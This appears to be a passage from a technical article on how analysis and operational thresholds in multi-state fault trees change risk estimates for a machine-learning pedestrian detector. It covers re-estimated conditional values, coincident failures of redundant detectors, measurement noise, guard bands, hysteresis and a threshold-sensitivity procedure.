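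If R has no convenient formula, the analyst may have to estimate the density by simulation. One way is to run the model at two nearby thresholds and divide the difference in output by the distance between the thresholds, but Au and Cao warn that this produces spurious results unless the number of simulated cases grows as the distance shrinks.

In a simulation of 10,000 demands from the example, only about 9 would have error rates between 8.0% and 8.1%, and chance would typically change that count by a third. About 191 would have error rates between 7% and 9%, and that count would typically vary by only 7%. But the density changes over that wider range, so the estimate would be about 4% too high on average. Au and Cao use kernel smoothing, which involves the same trade-off and gives more weight to simulated cases closer to the threshold.

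### When the conditional values follow the data

All these results assume that the conditional values stay at 0.01, 0.05 and 1. But raising b from 8% to 10% puts worse demands into the degraded band and leaves only the worst in the failed band, so the average error rate rises in both. An analyst could remeasure those averages after each move and use them as the conditional values.

If the analyst does this, the total miss probability cannot change. Let pᵢ be the probability of state i and mᵢ the mean error rate within its band. Their product, pᵢmᵢ, is the integral of r × f(r) over the band, which is the band's contribution to the overall mean. The bands cover every possible error rate once, so adding their contributions gives the integral over the whole range:

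p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ = mean of R = 0.02

This is the law of total expectation, and it holds for any distribution, any number of bands and any thresholds. The table below shows how it works in the example.

| Failed threshold b | Mean R in degraded band | Mean R in failed band | Misses per 10,000 demands: nominal + degraded + failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.84% | 8% | 118.8 + 41.4 + 39.8 = 200 |
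| 8% | 5.37% | 10% | 118.8 + 62.9 + 18.3 = 200 |
| 10% | 5.69% | 12% | 118.8 + 73.1 + 8.1 = 200 |

Moving the threshold transfers misses from one band to another without creating or removing any. The derivative has the same explanation. With re-estimated values, a change in b has three effects on M:

- Demands near b move to a state with a lower conditional value: −f(b)(m₃ − m₂)
- The degraded mean rises, because the new demands are worse than the band's average: +f(b)(b − m₂)
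- The failed mean rises, because the band loses its mildest demands: +f(b)(m₃ − b)

At 8% these are −0.042, +0.024 and +0.018, which cancel. Fixed conditional values include only the first effect.

Sensitivity to an analysis threshold is therefore a sign that the conditional values do not follow the data. The size of the discrepancy is easy to find by subtracting the true mean from the estimate:

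M − 0.02 = p₁(c₁ − m₁) + p₂(c₂ − m₂) + p₃(c₃ − m₃)

In the example, the model predicts 328 misses in 10,000 demands, and the detector makes 200. The model counts 165 too many misses in the failed state, 32 too few in the nominal state and 4 too few in the degraded state. Raising b reduces the estimate mainly because the model then applies the pessimistic value of 1 to fewer demands.

Moving a threshold distorts the result much less if the analyst starts with the correct average for each band, even if those averages then stay fixed. If the conditional values were the means for the original bands (1.37%, 5.37% and 10%), the elasticity for b would be 0.17 instead of 2.1. Moving b to 10% without updating these values would lower the miss probability by about 3%, and moving b to 6% would raise it by about 7%.

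If the analyst keeps the value of 1 out of caution, the elasticity measures how much the result depends on that caution. A less cautious estimate needs evidence about the error rate in the worst conditions, and raising the threshold cannot provide that evidence.

If an operational threshold switches the detector off, moving that threshold changes the true miss probability, which would be 6.6% with b at 6%, 3.6% at 8% and 2.6% at 10%. These figures don't account for whatever the car did instead of using the detector.

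### Two components in the same conditions

Re-estimating the conditional values keeps the average correct, but the average is not enough for some fault trees. Suppose engineers add a second pedestrian detector, and the top event requires both detectors to miss. Suppose also that both have the same error rate R on any given demand, and that their misses are independent given R. The probability that both miss on that demand is then R², so calculating the probability of the top event requires the mean of R².

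The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. For the example's exponential distribution, both terms are 0.02², or 4 in 10,000. The detectors therefore miss together on 8.0 demands in 10,000, compared with 4.0 if they were treated as fully independent.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains this result for conventional software, where it goes back to a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee. Some demands are harder than others. When one program fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

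In one illustration, a randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together with probability 0.000034, but the correct figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases. Joint failures were much more common than they would be if the programs failed independently, but systems of three programs that took a majority vote were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs.

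*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) applies the same reasoning to machine-learning components, although the experiments it cites used ordinary software.

Bands capture only part of this dependence. With re-estimated means, the three-band model gives

0.865 × 0.0137² + 0.117 × 0.0537² + 0.018 × 0.10² = 0.00068

or 6.8 in 10,000, about 14% too low. The model treats every demand in a band as equally hard. It therefore keeps the tendency of the two detectors to be in a bad band together, but loses their tendency to do badly together on the harder demands within a band.

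Littlewood and colleagues express this as a sum of three terms: the result for independent components, the covariance between bands and the average covariance within bands. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. In the example, the terms are 4.0, 2.8 and 1.2 in 10,000, and a calculation that uses only the bands leaves out the last term.

Moving the failed threshold, b, hardly affects this error. The joint probability is 6.82 in 10,000 with b at 6%, 6.84 at 8% and 6.76 at 10%, a variation of about 1%. More than four fifths of the lost covariance is inside the nominal band, which contains most of the demands and whose limits do not depend on b. Lowering the degraded threshold from 4% to 2% reduces the error slightly more, giving a joint probability of 7.0 in 10,000. A result can therefore be wrong even if it barely changes when the thresholds move, and an analyst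 who tested only b would not notice the error.

The nuclear industry has used a similar sum over categories. In *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (2004), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues studied a reactor protection system with two channels and fewer than 20 types of demand. For each type, they multiplied the two channels' failure probabilities and weighted the product by how often that type occurs, then added the results. They considered this reasonable for hardware because every demand of a given type needs the same equipment to work. They warned that the results would be too optimistic if the failure probability varied within a type.

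A band of error rates always has such variation. Bishop and colleagues point out that using the highest failure probability in each category makes the answer safe. For the two detectors, however, the failed band extends to an error rate of 100%, so this method would give 204 joint misses in 10,000, which is too pessimistic to be useful.

*Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) provides a tighter limit. For a given average, the joint failure probability is highest when every demand is either as easy or as hard as possible. In a band from l to h with mean m, the largest possible mean of R² is (l + h)m − lh. Applying this formula to each band gives a maximum of 13.7 in 10,000. An analyst who knew only the thresholds, state probabilities and band means could therefore say that the joint probability is between 6.8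 and 13.7 in 10,000.

That range assumes that the detectors have only R in common, but two networks may make the same mistake on the same picture for reasons unrelated to the weather or the light. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, compared networks that performed the same image-classification task. Even when the networks had different training data, designs and starting weights, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits reduced the correlation more, but the benefit still fell well short of what independent errors would bring.

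Shared conditions alone give the two example detectors a correlation of only 0.02. If the correlation were 0.60, with the same 2% error rate, both would miss on about 122 demands in 10,000. The experiments used small academic image sets, so 0.60 is not an estimate for pedestrian detectors, but a correlation that high would affect the result far more than any choice of bands.

Measuring joint misses directly avoids the problem. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes reliability metrics for groups of redundant detectors at the level of individual objects, which is close to the unit the fault tree uses.

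In the original example, the brake's failure probability is the same on every demand. Bishop and colleagues note that two components fail independently if one's failure probability is constant, however much the other's varies. Using the bands therefore loses no accuracy in this example.

If the brake's failure probability does vary and only its 1% average is known, the worst-case method assigns as many brake failures as possible to the detector's worst state. The detector is in its failed state on 1.8% of demands, so all the brake failures could occur there. With the re-estimated mean error rate of 10%, the top-event probability would be 0.01 × 0.10, or 10 in 10,000, compared with 2 in 10,000 under independence. This estimate is slightly optimistic, because the brake failures could coincide with the highest error rates within the failed band.

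### Gates that count only failed states

In some multi-state trees, the top event depends directly on the states, for example when the analyst defines it as two detectors both being in the failed state. The calculation then uses state probabilities and no conditional values, so re-estimating the band means cannot compensate for a moved threshold.

For one detector, the probability of the failed state is S(b). Moving b from 6% to 10% lowers it from 0.0498 to 0.0067, a factor of e², or 7.4. If two detectors enter the failed state independently, the AND gate squares the probability, which also squares the factor.

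| Detectors in the AND gate | All failed, b = 6% | All failed, b = 10% | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0498 | 0.0067 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.000045 | 55 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.0000003 | 403 |

The same thing happens to the elasticity. For one detector it is b × f(b)/S(b), which for the exponential distribution is b/0.02, or 4 at a threshold of 8%. With n independent detectors, the probability that all have failed is S(b)ⁿ, and its derivative is −n × S(b)ⁿ⁻¹ × f(b). Multiplying by b and dividing by S(b)ⁿ gives an elasticity, in size, of

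n × b × f(b) / S(b)

The elasticity for n detectors in an AND gate is n times the elasticity for one, so it is 8 for a pair and 12 for three. It multiplies because the same threshold defines failure for every detector. If each detector had its own threshold and the analyst moved only one, the elasticity would be 4, the same as for a single detector. For two independent detectors in an OR gate, the elasticity is 3.96, slightly below the value for one.

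AND gates also amplify the error from keeping conditional values fixed when a threshold moves. If the tree multiplies the miss probabilities of two independent detectors and the values stay at 0.01, 0.05 and 1, the elasticity doubles from 2.1 to 4.2. Moving b from 6% to 10% then divides the result by 8.3 instead of 2.9. With re-estimated means, the result would be 4 in 10,000 at every threshold.

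Amplification is a particular concern because engineers add redundant components when they need very low failure probabilities. In a redundant system, a small and apparently harmless change to the definition of failure can change the estimate more than a real improvement to one component.

The factor of 55 also depends on the two detectors being independent. If they had the same error rate on every demand, they would cross the threshold together, and the AND gate would not square the probability of the failed state. With b at 8%, both would be in the failed state on 183 demands in 10,000, compared with 3.4 if they were independent. Moving b from 6% to 10% would divide the probability that both are in that state by only 7.4. Assuming independence therefore makes the estimate both lower and more sensitive to the threshold.

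## Handling components that sit near a threshold

Moving a threshold changes the risk estimate because some demands end up in a different state. If a component's error rate is close to the threshold, a small change in that rate, or a small mistake in measuring it, can have the same effect.

### The boundary effect

The example's conditional value jumps from 0.05 to 1 when the error rate rises from 7.9% to 8.1%, then stays at 1 even if the error rate rises to 30%. Engineers who cut the error rate in a dark, wet condition from 30% to 8.1% would prevent almost three quarters of the misses there, but the fault tree would show no benefit.

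Risk matrices, tables that assign a hazard a priority level based on ratings of its frequency and severity, have the same weakness. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a matrix can give identical ratings to very different risks (range compression). Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random ones.

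Grouping error rates into bands can reverse a comparison that also involves frequency, although it can't reverse the order of the error rates themselves. Suppose the detector has an error rate of 7.9% in fog, which accounts for 10% of demands, and 8.1% in heavy snow, which accounts for 1%. In the model, fog contributes 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the miss probability and snow contributes 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so snow looks twice as important. Fog actually causes almost ten times as many misses (0.0079 against 0.00081). Most of this distortion comes from the conditional value of 1. With the band averages of 5.4% and 10%, the model would rank fog first.

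Better-designed categories help only partly. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a risk-communication group at Cambridge University, describes a matrix whose cells get larger as the risk increases. The UK's 2020 National Risk Register used this shape. In a study, people using this kind of matrix answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly.

### How precisely tests can measure an error rate

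An analyst usually has to estimate error rates from a limited number of trials. Suppose the detector makes 14 errors in 200 trials under one condition (one combination of light, weather and distance). The observed rate is 7%, which is in the degraded band, but the true rate could easily be above 8%.

To calculate how likely that is, the analyst needs a prior, a distribution that describes which error rates were plausible before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 14 errors and 186 correct outputs, it becomes a beta distribution with parameters 15 and 187. Under this distribution, the probability that the rate is above 8% is about 0.35, which equals the probability of 14 or fewer errors in 201 trials at a rate of exactly 8%.

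Distinguishing 7% from 8% takes far more trials. At a true rate of 8%, the observed rate has a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92 / n), where n is the number of trials. Chance puts a result more than 1.645 standard errors below the true rate about 5% of the time. For an observed 7% to be that far below 8%, the analyst needs

n = 1.645² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.01² ≈ 2,000

Even with this many trials, the test gives a clear answer only about half the time, because a detector with a true rate of 7% will score above 7% in about half of all tests. Raising the chance of a clear answer to 80% takes about 4,400 trials. Farhad and colleagues use this type of calculation, called power analysis, to decide how many samples SafeML should collect before comparing them with the training data.

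SafeML's original workflow requests more data when a distance is slightly above the threshold and takes action, such as calling an operator, when it is far above. An analyst could save effort in a similar way by running 200 trials in every condition and reserving the thousands of extra trials for conditions close to the 4% or 8% threshold.

### Why noise enlarges the failed state

Measurement errors move more of the example detector's conditions up a band than down, so they don't cancel out even over many conditions. This happens because many more conditions lie just below the 8% threshold than just above it. The density of conditions at 7% is 2.7 times the density at 9%.

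The size of the effect has a simple formula. Suppose the analyst divides driving into many equally common conditions whose true error rates follow the example's exponential distribution, with mean μ = 0.02, and runs n trials in each. For a condition with error rate r, the number of errors, K, approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean nr. Averaging over all possible values of r gives

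Pr(K = k) = ∫ [e^(−nr)(nr)^k / k!] × [e^(−r/μ) / μ] dr = (1 − q)q^k

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and q = nμ / (1 + nμ). This is a geometric distribution, in which each additional error multiplies the probability by q. Adding up the probabilities from k upwards gives

Pr(K ≥ k) = q^k

With 200 trials, nμ is 4 and q is 0.8. An observed rate above 8% requires at least 17 errors, so the share of conditions observed above the threshold is 0.8¹⁷, or 2.3%, compared with a true share of 1.8%. With 50 trials, q is 0.5 and a rate above 8% requires at least 5 errors, so the observed share is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%.

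These figures exclude conditions with an observed rate of exactly 8%, which is 16 errors in 200 trials or 4 in 50. Counting them as failed raises the shares to 0.8¹⁶ = 2.8% and 0.5⁴ = 6.3%. The table also shows the top-event estimate when the analyst treats ties at 4% the same way.

| Trials per condition | Failed share, ties in lower band | Failed share, ties in higher band | Top events per 10,000, ties in lower band | Top events per 10,000, ties in higher band |
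|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 200 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| True rates known | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Testing each condition 50 times can therefore more than double the estimated risk of the same detector.

The rule for ties matters only for observed rates, which can take only a limited number of values. True rates follow a continuous distribution, so the probability that one is exactly 8% is zero. The example's written justification counts exactly 8% as failed, so the higher figures apply. The opposite default is common in measurement. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which reproduces the metrology guide JCGM 106, treats a limit as part of the permitted range unless the specification says otherwise.

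A fixed rule for results that fall exactly on a threshold takes no extra work and stops an analyst from deciding each case after seeing its effect on the risk estimate. Stating the rule as a count, such as "16 or more errors in 200 trials", also prevents disputes over rounding. However, the rule does not remove noise in the test results, which inflates the failed share whichever way ties are classified.

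*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows this inflation in measures of how much a machine-learning model's performance differs between groups of people. On average, the observed variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance. In one simulation, the model had a true accuracy of 80% for each of 100 groups of 50 people, so the true variance was zero. Over 1,000 repetitions, the usual 95% intervals for the variance never included zero.

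They found a similar problem in census data. The true positive rate of a classifier that predicted income appeared to differ by age and race, but after they corrected for noise, the data were consistent with no difference.

In the detector example, the true variance is 0.0004. The average sampling variance with 50 trials is 0.02 / 50, which is also 0.0004, so noise doubles the observed variance. With 200 trials, noise increases it by a quarter.

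### Splitting a condition between states

An analyst can divide a borderline condition among the states according to their posterior probabilities, meaning their probabilities after the test, rather than assign it to just one. Under the uniform prior, a condition with 14 errors in 200 trials would be 0.35 failed, 0.63 degraded and 0.02 nominal. One more error would raise the failed share to about 0.45, and another to about 0.56, so the share does not jump suddenly at 16 errors. This differs from fuzzy membership, which can keep a component partly in two states however much it has been tested.

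The accuracy of the split depends on the prior, and the uniform prior is a poor choice here because it treats an error rate of 50% as just as plausible as one of 1%. If the analyst used it for every condition and averaged the results, the failed share would be about 4.1% with 200 trials and 13.5% with 50. Both figures are worse than those from assigning each condition to a single state.

If the prior is the example's true exponential distribution, the failed share of the condition with 14 errors falls from 0.35 to about 0.10. The average failed share over all conditions is then exactly 1.8% for any number of trials. Splitting a condition between states does not change the miss probability assigned to each state. If the failed state still has a miss probability of 1, even a 0.10 chance of being in it adds 0.10 to the condition's miss probability.

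### Estimating the distribution behind the measurements

Analysts rarely know how true error rates are distributed across conditions, but they can estimate the distribution by fitting a hierarchical model to the test results from all the conditions together. One level of the model describes how the true rates vary between conditions, and the other describes how the test results vary around each true rate. The analyst then calculates the failed share from the first level.

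The exponential distribution in the example has only one unknown, its mean. Noise does not change the average observed rate, which is 2% with either 50 or 200 trials, so the model recovers the correct failed share of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. Lum and colleagues use a simpler correction, subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance. They warn that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, adds more noise, which must also be subtracted.

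The failed share depends on the shape of the distribution, so a corrected variance is not enough to determine it. A detector with an error rate of 8% in a tenth of conditions and 1.33% in the rest would have the same mean and variance as the example detector, but a failed share of 10%. With 50 trials per condition, an analyst would need results from a few hundred conditions to tell the two distributions apart.

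*Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) identifies the same limitation in the triple-goal method, which aims to estimate the individual values, their ranking and their overall distribution together. The method relies heavily on the quality of the prior. An analyst who uses a hierarchical model therefore exchanges an error that more testing would reduce for an assumption that has to be defended, especially for the rare conditions that make up the failed state.

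Using the model to improve the estimate for each condition, then counting the estimates at or above 8%, gives too low a share. The model pulls extreme results towards the overall average, which makes individual estimates more accurate but leaves too few of them in the tail. *Empirical and Constrained Empirical Bayes Variance Estimation* (2019) describes this problem in survey statistics, where direct estimates are too spread out and Bayesian estimates are not spread out enough. In the detector example, the improved estimate for a condition with k errors in n trials is (k + 1) / (n + 50). The estimated share of conditions at or above 8% would be 1.4% with 200 trials and 0.8% with 50, compared with the true 1.8%.

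Sometimes a condition must be assigned a single state, for example when a car must either slow down or keep its speed. *Classification Loss Function for Parameter Ensembles in Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Ginestet, Best and Richardson, 2011) derives the best rule from the relative severity of the two possible mistakes. If wrongly placing a unit above the threshold has a loss of p, and wrongly placing it below has a loss of 1 − p, the best choice is "above" whenever the posterior probability of being above exceeds p.

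If overlooking a failed condition is four times as bad as a false alarm, a condition should count as failed when its probability of being failed is above 0.2. The condition with 14 errors would then count as failed under the uniform prior, which gives a probability of 0.35, but not under the exponential prior, which gives 0.10.

### Guard bands

Measurement specialists often handle borderline results by setting the limit for accepting a measured value apart from the limit that the true value must meet. JCGM 106 calls the interval between the two limits a guard band, and distinguishes two wrong decisions: false acceptance (accepting an item that does not meet the specification) and false rejection (rejecting one that does). Without a guard band, either mistake can have a probability of up to 50% when the measurement is very close to the limit. A guard band makes one mistake less likely but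 the other more likely.

In one of the guide's examples, a machine makes resistors of which 10 in 100 are outside the specified range. The manufacturer tests each resistor and accepts it only if its measured value falls within a slightly narrower range. This rejects 9 of the 10 bad resistors and lets 1 through, but it also rejects 7 of the 90 good ones.

A guard band can also protect against false rejection. OIML calculates that, with a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%, police should issue a ticket only when the radar reads 107 km/h or above if they want to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding.

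For the detector, false acceptance means treating a failed condition as nominal or degraded, and false rejection means treating a nominal or degraded condition as failed. The table compares three rules for 1,000 conditions, each tested in 200 trials. About 18 of these conditions have true error rates above 8%. Each of the two guard bands limits one type of mistake, keeping its probability below 5% for a condition whose true error rate is exactly 8%.

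| Errors needed to count as failed | Conditions counted as failed | False rejections | False acceptances | Top events per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (no guard band) | 28 | 14 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 10 (guards against false acceptance) | 107 | 89 | Fewer than 1 | 11.9 |
| 24 (guards against false rejection) | 5 | Fewer than 1 | 14 | 2.1 |

The cautious rule catches nearly every failed condition, but five in six of the conditions it classifies as failed are false alarms, and it almost triples the risk estimate. The rule with a limit of 24 errors misses most of the failed conditions and brings the estimate below the acceptance target of 2.5. An analyst should therefore always state which mistake a guard band is meant to prevent.

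Guard bands make the most sense for operational thresholds, where engineers can weigh the consequences of each mistake. At an analysis threshold, they add a deliberate bias to the state probabilities, so a hierarchical model is more suitable if the aim is an accurate estimate.

### Rates that change over time

Estimating an error rate during operation is harder because the true rate may change while the system is collecting data. A common approach is to average results over a recent window. A longer window reduces noise but is more likely to mix results from before and after a change.

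Pambukyan and Nersisyan (2026), in *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching*, calculate this trade-off for a process that alternates between two regimes. The system assigns each window to the regime whose mean is closer to the window's average. A single switch inside the window, averaged over all its possible positions and both directions, leads to a wrong answer exactly half the time. The reason is that each window has a mirror image with the same mixture of results but the opposite correct answer. The overall probability of error is therefore at most

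P(m) + s(m − 1)/2

where m is the window length, P(m) is the probability of error in a window without a switch, and s is the probability of a switch at each step.

For example, suppose a detector has an error rate of 2% with a clean lens and 14% with a dirty one, spends half its time in each condition, and switches once per 1,000 demands on average. The midpoint between the two rates is 8%. The formula gives a maximum error of about 14% for a window of 25 demands, 8% for 50, 7% for 100 and 10% for 200. The best of these windows is 100 demands, because most of the error comes from noise in shorter windows and from switches in longer ones.

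Experiments on learned components show the same trade-off. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), short windows worked better for abrupt changes and long ones for gradual changes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found that the latest observation alone predicted failures poorly, and that longer windows improved accuracy but usually slowed detection. The best length also varied between prediction methods, so an analyst can't simply copy a window from another system.

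If the rate stays close to a threshold, noise can make the system switch back and forth. *Eureka* (2026) describes this problem in an AI system for scientific research that moves between two modes, and solves it with separate thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. Engineers call this hysteresis, and industrial alarms often use it too. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical plants, a high alarm starts when a measurement reaches a limit L and stops only when it falls below L − h, where h is a fixed margin.

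The effect on a state model is easy to calculate if the windows don't overlap and the true rate is constant. Let u be the probability that a window's observed rate is high enough to enter the failed state, and d the probability that it is low enough to leave. In the long run,

Share of windows in the failed state = u / (u + d)

Transitions per window = 2ud / (u + d)

The table applies these formulas to a detector with a constant true rate of 7%, which belongs in the degraded band. The detector enters the failed state when its observed rate is 8% or more. It leaves when the observed rate falls below 8% or, under the alternative rule, below a separate return threshold of 6%.

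| Window length | Return threshold | Transitions in 16,000 demands | Share of windows in failed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8% | 35 | 33% |
| 200 | 6% | 23 | 57% |
| 800 | 8% | 5 | 15% |
| 800 | 6% | 3 | 56% |

Here the longer window reduces the number of transitions and the time wrongly spent in the failed state, although it would respond more slowly to a real change. The separate return threshold also reduces the number of transitions, but it keeps the detector in the failed state longer after each false alarm.

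Hysteresis is useful when changing state is disruptive, for example if a car brakes each time it enters the failed state. A threshold used only for analysis triggers no such action, so hysteresis is unnecessary there. But if the real system uses hysteresis, its state at an observed rate between 6% and 8% depends on what happened earlier. The analyst then can't calculate the state probability from the distribution of R alone, and has to simulate the switching rule or measure how much time the system spends in each state.

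## Testing the thresholds of a whole model

The pedestrian example has one learned component and two thresholds, so a formula is enough to show what each threshold does. A fault tree for a complete vehicle may contain dozens of thresholds, and several components may share one. An analyst then has to run the whole model repeatedly with different thresholds and record what changes.

### The procedure

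1. List every threshold in the model, and mark each one as operational or analysis.
2. Give each threshold a range based on its written justification.
3. For every setting, recompute the state probabilities from the raw error rates.
4. Run the model twice at each setting, once with fixed conditional values and once with values re-estimated for the new bands.
5. Move each threshold across its range while the others stay at their original values.
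6. Move the thresholds jointly.
7. For each run, record the top-event probability, the ranking of the contributors, and whether the system meets its acceptance target.
8. Find the break-even threshold, which is the value at which the estimate exactly meets the target, and report it beside the justified range.

The list should include thresholds hidden inside definitions, such as how late a detection can come before it counts as a miss. A threshold that defines failure for several components should be listed once, so that changing it affects all of them. Changing an operational threshold changes the design, so its range should cover only settings engineers could build.

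A uniform margin is easier to set than a justified range, but it may be far too narrow or too wide. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which tests a system for checking upgrades to AI components, scales four acceptance thresholds together by 10% in each direction. No unsafe upgrade went live at any setting, but the checks blocked 37.5% of faulty candidates with the looser thresholds, 75% with the defaults and 100% with the stricter ones. The 10% margin is a round number, and reasonable engineers might disagree about where to set the thresholds by more than that.

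In the pedestrian example, the written justification for the 8% failed threshold gives a range of 7% to 10%. The 4% degraded threshold has no written justification, but it could plausibly be as low as 2.5%, the error rate at which the detector and brake together just meet the target on an individual encounter. It could also be as high as 5%, because the failed threshold was set at 8% only to be twice the degraded threshold, and 5% is half of 10%.

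An analyst can recompute the state probabilities only if they have kept the error rate for each condition and the share of demands it accounts for. If they recorded only that 11.7% of demands were degraded, they can't tell how many came from conditions with error rates above 5%. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a method that produces suitable data. It divides a system's operating conditions into situations, such as a rainy, windy night, estimates a component's failure probability in each one, and weights these estimates by how often each situation occurs. On an object detector for road scenes, the method exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure probability hid.

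With a limited number of situations, the state probabilities change in jumps as a threshold moves. Suppose one situation accounts for 3% of demands and has an error rate of 8.4%. Raising the failed threshold from 8.3% to 8.5% moves all of those demands from failed to degraded at once, and raising it further may change nothing. Evenly spaced test values would show a jump but not its exact location, so the analyst should test a value on each side of every measured rate in the range.

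### Results for the pedestrian detector

With the conditional values fixed at 0.01, 0.05 and 1, the two ranges give the following numbers of top events per 10,000 demands. The target is 2.5.

| Degraded threshold | Failed threshold 7% | Failed threshold 8% | Failed threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 4% | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The degraded threshold can determine whether the car meets its target, but the analyst has to vary both thresholds together to see this. If the failed threshold is 10%, the car meets the target with a degraded threshold of 4% and misses it with one of 2.5%. The middle row and middle column show the results of changing one threshold at a time. When only the degraded threshold changes, the car misses its target at 2.5%, 4% and 5%.

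The effects of the two thresholds on the probability add up here, so lowering the degraded threshold from 4% to 2.5% adds 0.6 top events per 10,000 demands in every column. In larger models, the effects may not add up. Ballester Ripoll and Leonelli (2025) point out in *Global sensitivity analysis of uncertain parameters in Bayesian networks* that changing inputs one at a time misses effects that appear only when several change together. In a fault tree, this happens when an AND gate multiplies probabilities that depend on different thresholds.

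With re-estimated conditional values, all nine settings give 2.0 in 10,000, so the car always meets its target. The two sets of runs therefore lead to opposite decisions at seven of the nine settings.

The ranking of contributors is also unstable. The next table shows how many misses per 10,000 demands the model attributes to each state.

| Degraded and failed thresholds | Fixed values: nominal, degraded, failed | Re-estimated values: nominal, degraded, failed |
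|---|---|---|
| 4% and 8% | 86, 59, 183 | 119, 63, 18 |
| 4% and 10% | 86, 64, 67 | 119, 73, 8 |
| 2.5% and 10% | 71, 140, 67 | 71, 121, 8 |

With fixed values, each of the three states is the largest contributor at one of these settings, so a team using the ranking to decide where to improve the detector could focus on any of the three, depending on the setting. With re-estimated values, the failed state contributes least at all nine settings, but the order of the other two still depends on where the nominal band ends. A wider band contains more demands and so tends to contain more misses.

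### Break-even thresholds

The car meets its target exactly when the miss probability is 0.025. With the degraded threshold at 4%, the break-even value of the failed threshold, b, satisfies

0.01 + 0.04 × 0.1353 + 0.95 S(b) = 0.025

where S(b) is the share of demands with an error rate above b. This gives S(b) = 0.0101, and solving e^(−b/0.02) = 0.0101 gives b = 9.2%.

| Threshold moved | Original value | Justified range | Break-even value |
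|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded only | 4% | 2.5% to 5% | None |
| Failed only | 8% | 7% to 10% | 9.2% |
| Both, with failed at twice degraded | 4% and 8% | 3.5% and 7%, up to 5% and 10% | 4.5% and 9.0% |

The degraded threshold has no break-even value because even raising it to 8%, which eliminates the degraded band, leaves the estimate at 2.8 in 10,000. The failed threshold's break-even value is inside its justified range, so the acceptance decision depends on which value in that range is chosen. If the break-even value had been 12%, the car would have missed its target at every value in the range, and the choice would not have affected the decision.

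A break-even value applies only while the other thresholds are fixed. The failed threshold's break-even value is 11.2% if the degraded threshold is 2.5%, and 8.8% if the degraded threshold is 5%. Only 8.8% is within the justified range.

In the third row of the table, the failed threshold is always twice the degraded threshold, which was the reason for setting it at 8%. The two thresholds therefore move together, and the analyst can't pair 2.5% with 10%. The estimate then falls from 4.6 to 2.0 in 10,000 across the range.

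An analyst could also consider every pair of values within the two ranges. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) suggests treating an uncertain failure threshold as a random variable. If all pairs in the example are equally likely, about 19% meet the target.

The 19% describes how often an analyst choosing thresholds at random would approve the car. It is not the probability that the car is safe enough, because an analysis threshold has no true value to discover. A machine part, by contrast, may have a real failure threshold that engineers know only roughly, such as the load at which it breaks.

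### Why state probabilities have to move together

Varying each state probability directly, for example by 20% in each direction, is quicker than using the raw error rates, but most of the resulting combinations could not come from any threshold. Bertens and colleagues explain why with the breast-lesion network described earlier.

In that network, one threshold age sets four probabilities. Two of them, the share x of benign cases below that age and the share y of malignant cases below it, determine the other two.

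In their data, 54% of lesions were benign. One particular shape occurred in 16% of benign lesions and 71% of malignant ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a lesion of this shape in a younger patient is benign is

Pr(benign) = (0.54 × 0.16 × x) / (0.54 × 0.16 × x + 0.46 × 0.71 × y)

This is a sensitivity function, which gives the network's output for every combination of the inputs under study, here x and y. Each threshold age produces only one of these combinations. As the age rises, more patients of both kinds may join the younger group and none can leave it, so x and y follow a path along which neither decreases.

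Using their line y = x − 0.21 for this path leaves a single variable:

Pr(benign) = 0.0864x / (0.0864x + 0.3266(x − 0.21))

This function produces the fall from 31% to 26% described earlier.

The line is an approximation. It gives negative values of y when x is below 0.21. A threshold above every patient's age puts everybody in the younger group, so x and y must both be 1. The correct probability is then 21%, but the line gives 25%. Bertens and colleagues also fitted a line that predicts x from y. When x is 0.3, the first line gives a probability of 47% and the second gives 59%. An analyst who has the raw data can count the cases on each side of every threshold instead of using either line.

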